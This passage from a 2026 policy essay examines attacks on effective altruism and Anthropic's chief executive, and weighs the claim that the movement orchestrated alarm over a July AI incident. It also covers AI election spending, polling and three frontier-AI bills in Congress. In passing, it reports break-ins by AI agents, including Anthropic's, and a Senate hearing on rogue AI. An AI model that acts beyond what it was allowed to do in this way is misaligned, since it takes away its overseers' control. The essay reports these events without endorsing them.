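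A week later, in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) published parts of a memo circulating in the White House. Its writer, a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House, claimed that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and "future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser names Amodei as one of the movement's builders and calls his family and professional ties "the Anthropic knot". The adviser also lists abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but doesn't connect any of them to Amodei. One senior official told the reporters that White House staff had earlier advised against a meeting because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump.

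The memo exaggerates real beliefs. Effective altruists count a foreigner's life as equal to a citizen's, not above it, and they send money abroad because saving a life there costs far less. The line about shrimp probably comes from Rethink Priorities, which tried to estimate how much different animals can suffer. DataRepublican reads Rethink Priorities' figures as making 32 shrimp equal to one human but concedes that the researchers say they aren't measuring absolute worth. As for future people, Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61% would direct the movement's resources to people and animals suffering now and 35% leaned towards long-term causes.

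Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, made a more thoughtful attack. He wrote that AI safety advocates claim special knowledge of humanity's probable course, just as Lenin's followers claimed to know where history was going, and that both conclude an enlightened few must restrain everyone else. His argument is a fair warning to anyone who would impose a slowdown on an unwilling public, but it is weaker against people asking Congress for a law, since drug regulators also restrain others based on expert forecasts.

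DataRepublican revives the objection behind Pascal's mugging, arguing that if extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero justifies any measure, and sceptics would have to prove that AI is perfectly safe. But most people who campaign on AI risk think the chance is substantial, so the real dispute is over the evidence for their estimates.

### Did effective altruists coordinate the alarm?

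The Stanford Review claims that effective altruists used the July incident for a "premeditated" campaign. The Review and DataRepublican are both hostile to the movement, but many of the ties they report are real and easy to check.

- Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the July letter. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for a grantmaker that had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation. Encode has taken money from funders linked to Jaan Tallinn.
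- METR and Redwood Research, whose staff investigated the July incident, have founders from the movement. Redwood has received money from Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest grantmaker.
- The two congressmen who introduced AI bills on 23 July, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, had both received donations from Anthropic.

The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post appeared. Three people shared the post within 15 minutes, including Encode's general counsel and *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, even though Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers.

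That is good evidence that Coxon planned his announcement and told some people beforehand, as people who resign in protest often do. Newspapers also often agree to hold an interview until a set time. But this isn't evidence that anyone directed the letter, the investigation, Coxon and Amodei as parts of one plan. The Stanford Review doesn't produce anything that might prove that, such as a message telling people what to do or a grant that depended on their doing it.

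The ties are weak evidence of central direction, because the field of AI safety is so small that undirected campaigns would usually have similar ties. Suppose investigators would find such ties in 95% of centrally directed campaigns and 90% of undirected ones. By Bayes' theorem, finding them should raise the odds of central direction by only about 6% (95/90 ≈ 1.06). These percentages are invented, but any realistic pair would be close together. The Stanford Review also uses a loose standard for membership. It calls Jason Crawford an effective altruist, though he is best known for promoting faster technological progress.

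Several facts count against the theory. OpenAI disclosed the July incident itself, and other break-ins by AI agents followed, including some by Anthropic's. Altman, whose allies blamed effective altruists for his firing in 2023, had no obvious reason to conspire with them. Josh Hawley, a very conservative senator, brought up the July incident at a Senate hearing on rogue AI. The movement also has no one who could give the order. AFP reports that it has neither a leader nor a spokesperson, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, run by Zachary Robinson, supports the movement without directing it. This last point is weaker than the others, because a handful of funders can still influence many organisations without commanding them.

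The movement's influence, however, is easy to document. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR's president and Kokotajlo both testified at that hearing, and that Representative Greg Casar began to worry about extinction after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares recalled a September meeting that began with one member of Congress and grew to about six, who asked how much time was left. The movement had spent more than ten years openly training people and preparing arguments for such a moment, and its critics are right that this gave it an advantage.

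A rival theory is that AI companies stirred up fear to win rules that would protect them. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", and a slowdown would suit whoever is ahead when it starts. Mowshowitz replies that companies trying to spread fear wouldn't discourage their own staff from discussing extinction, and that the most worried employees wouldn't have to resign before speaking. This is persuasive about the staff but less so about chief executives, who can believe a warning and still prefer the version of a rule that suits their company.

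### Replies, and critics on other grounds

Singer answered the administration in a newspaper column, saying that the memo overstated his importance and brought up his most controversial opinions without showing that they had influenced the movement. He has often complained that effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction by AI, which gives his defence some credibility. He now thinks that controlling AI is no longer a long-term question. He is most alarmed that Trump has made AI safety a partisan issue, as happened with climate change, because reducing the risk will take cooperation between countries.

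A later post on Singer's newsletter, Jamil (2026), *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, contrasts the lives saved by malaria nets with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. It adds that most people familiar with effective altruism approve of the movement. That majority is less impressive than it sounds, since people who choose to learn about a charity movement are more likely to be sympathetic to it.

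Robinson was milder, telling AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to honestly misunderstand them, and that the attention was a chance to explain them. He conceded that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but said global health has received much more money for many years.

People with no sympathy for Trump also criticized effective altruism. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) argued from the left that the movement's excesses are far worse than pessimism about AI. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

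The New Republic argues that the philosophy gives rich people moral cover. If only the total good matters, a billionaire can describe any fortune as a step towards future good works. The magazine doesn't accuse every effective altruist of this, but the charge fits Bankman-Fried well. It also objects to ranking causes against each other, and imagines a programme that spends $10,000 a week on finding jobs for former prisoners. It calculates that the same money could save as many as eight lives if spent on mosquito nets, though GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life implies fewer than two. The objection still holds at the lower number, because saving even one life a week would make the job programme look like a mistake, and many people think a community owes something to its own members whatever such comparisons show.

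The criticism hardest to dismiss comes from The Economist's editorial in the Hindustan Times. It calls the administration's attacks too crude, but warns that controlling AI will bring effective altruists great power, and that many of those in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with it. Effective altruists worry that a machine will pursue a single, fatally wrong goal, but a small group of people could do the same. Amodei's proposals would partly address this danger by giving the government a veto over his own company, but would still leave a few firms building the most powerful technology in the world.

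### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees compete over AI policy. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single set of light national rules. Brockman was funding this resistance to regulation in the same election season in which OpenAI's chief executive endorsed a slowdown. Public First supports candidates from both parties who favour safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and is its main source of money, according to the Stanford Review.

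In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht warned in mid-2026 that more money was coming. Thousands of employees were about to become rich as AI companies sold shares to the public, and many of them cared intensely about AI safety. Washington had only a handful of organisations ready to take their money, and most of these were committed to the same tactics. Leicht feared that giving large sums to so few organisations would provoke a backlash and perhaps discredit the cause. Some candidates had already stopped talking about AI because of the industry's spending. Carrick Flynn's defeat in Oregon, after a single donor had paid for most of his campaign, suggests that Leicht's fear is reasonable.

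Leicht's main example was a draft law by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into national law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked the override to murders and school shootings and left out the draft's benefits for safety.

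Safety groups fought the draft because they expected a better offer as public concern grew, and because they had allied themselves with unions and child safety campaigners who would never accept the override. Leicht, who says he likes the draft, replied that politicians who want to compromise on AI safety will now expect attack advertisements from the safety movement. He wants donors to build a much wider range of groups, including some that can work with Republicans and with presidential candidates in 2028.

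### What the public thinks

Americans wanted more regulation of AI before any of the summer's events. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each. The second ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

| | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
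| Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% |
| Government has done too much | 8% | 8% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |

The small rise in support for regulation could be due to chance, but the rise in opposition to data centres is too big to explain that way. If a campaign manufactured the public's unease about AI, it must have done so before the letter, the resignation and the essay.

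Most of this unease is about problems other than superintelligence. When asked what AI would do over the next ten years, 69% of respondents expected it to harm privacy, 61% children's safety online, and 58% jobs. Effective altruists have spent comparatively little effort on any of these problems.

Fear of extinction spread in September. Mowshowitz quotes the Democratic pollster David Shor, who found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The wording sets a low bar, because it combines "somewhat likely" with "could". Even so, 64% of American adults would be about 170 million people, while effective altruists number in the tens of thousands worldwide. Large majorities in both parties also wanted immediate government action, even after Shor reminded them of competition with China.

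Voters cared much less about AI than about many other issues. It ranked 22nd of 39 in importance, roughly level with crime, although its importance had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. Politicians could still ignore AI without losing much support. Many people who expect superintelligence would vote on AI alone, but such voters remain very rare.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. The news site Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but would not override stronger state laws.

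| Proposal | What sets it apart | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | People who would regulate AI much like other industries |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Moderates who want to test each generation |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do unintentionally, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Amodei's call for pacing |

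Trahan's bill does not override stronger state laws, so the safety groups that attacked her earlier draft got what they wanted on that point. It also lacks binding standards, roughly the loss Leicht had warned about.

Yudkowsky and Soares got much less. None of the three proposals would ban superintelligence or cap the computing power used in training, though one senator at the September hearing asked whether Congress should outlaw AI that improves itself. People who want America to build superintelligence first would dislike all three, and Sacks's reaction to Amodei's plan suggests that the White House would too.

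The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing a fast takeoff, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If Anthropic's models keep improving at the doubled pace that METR measured in October, they will make as much progress in that time as they would have made in about three years at the old pace.
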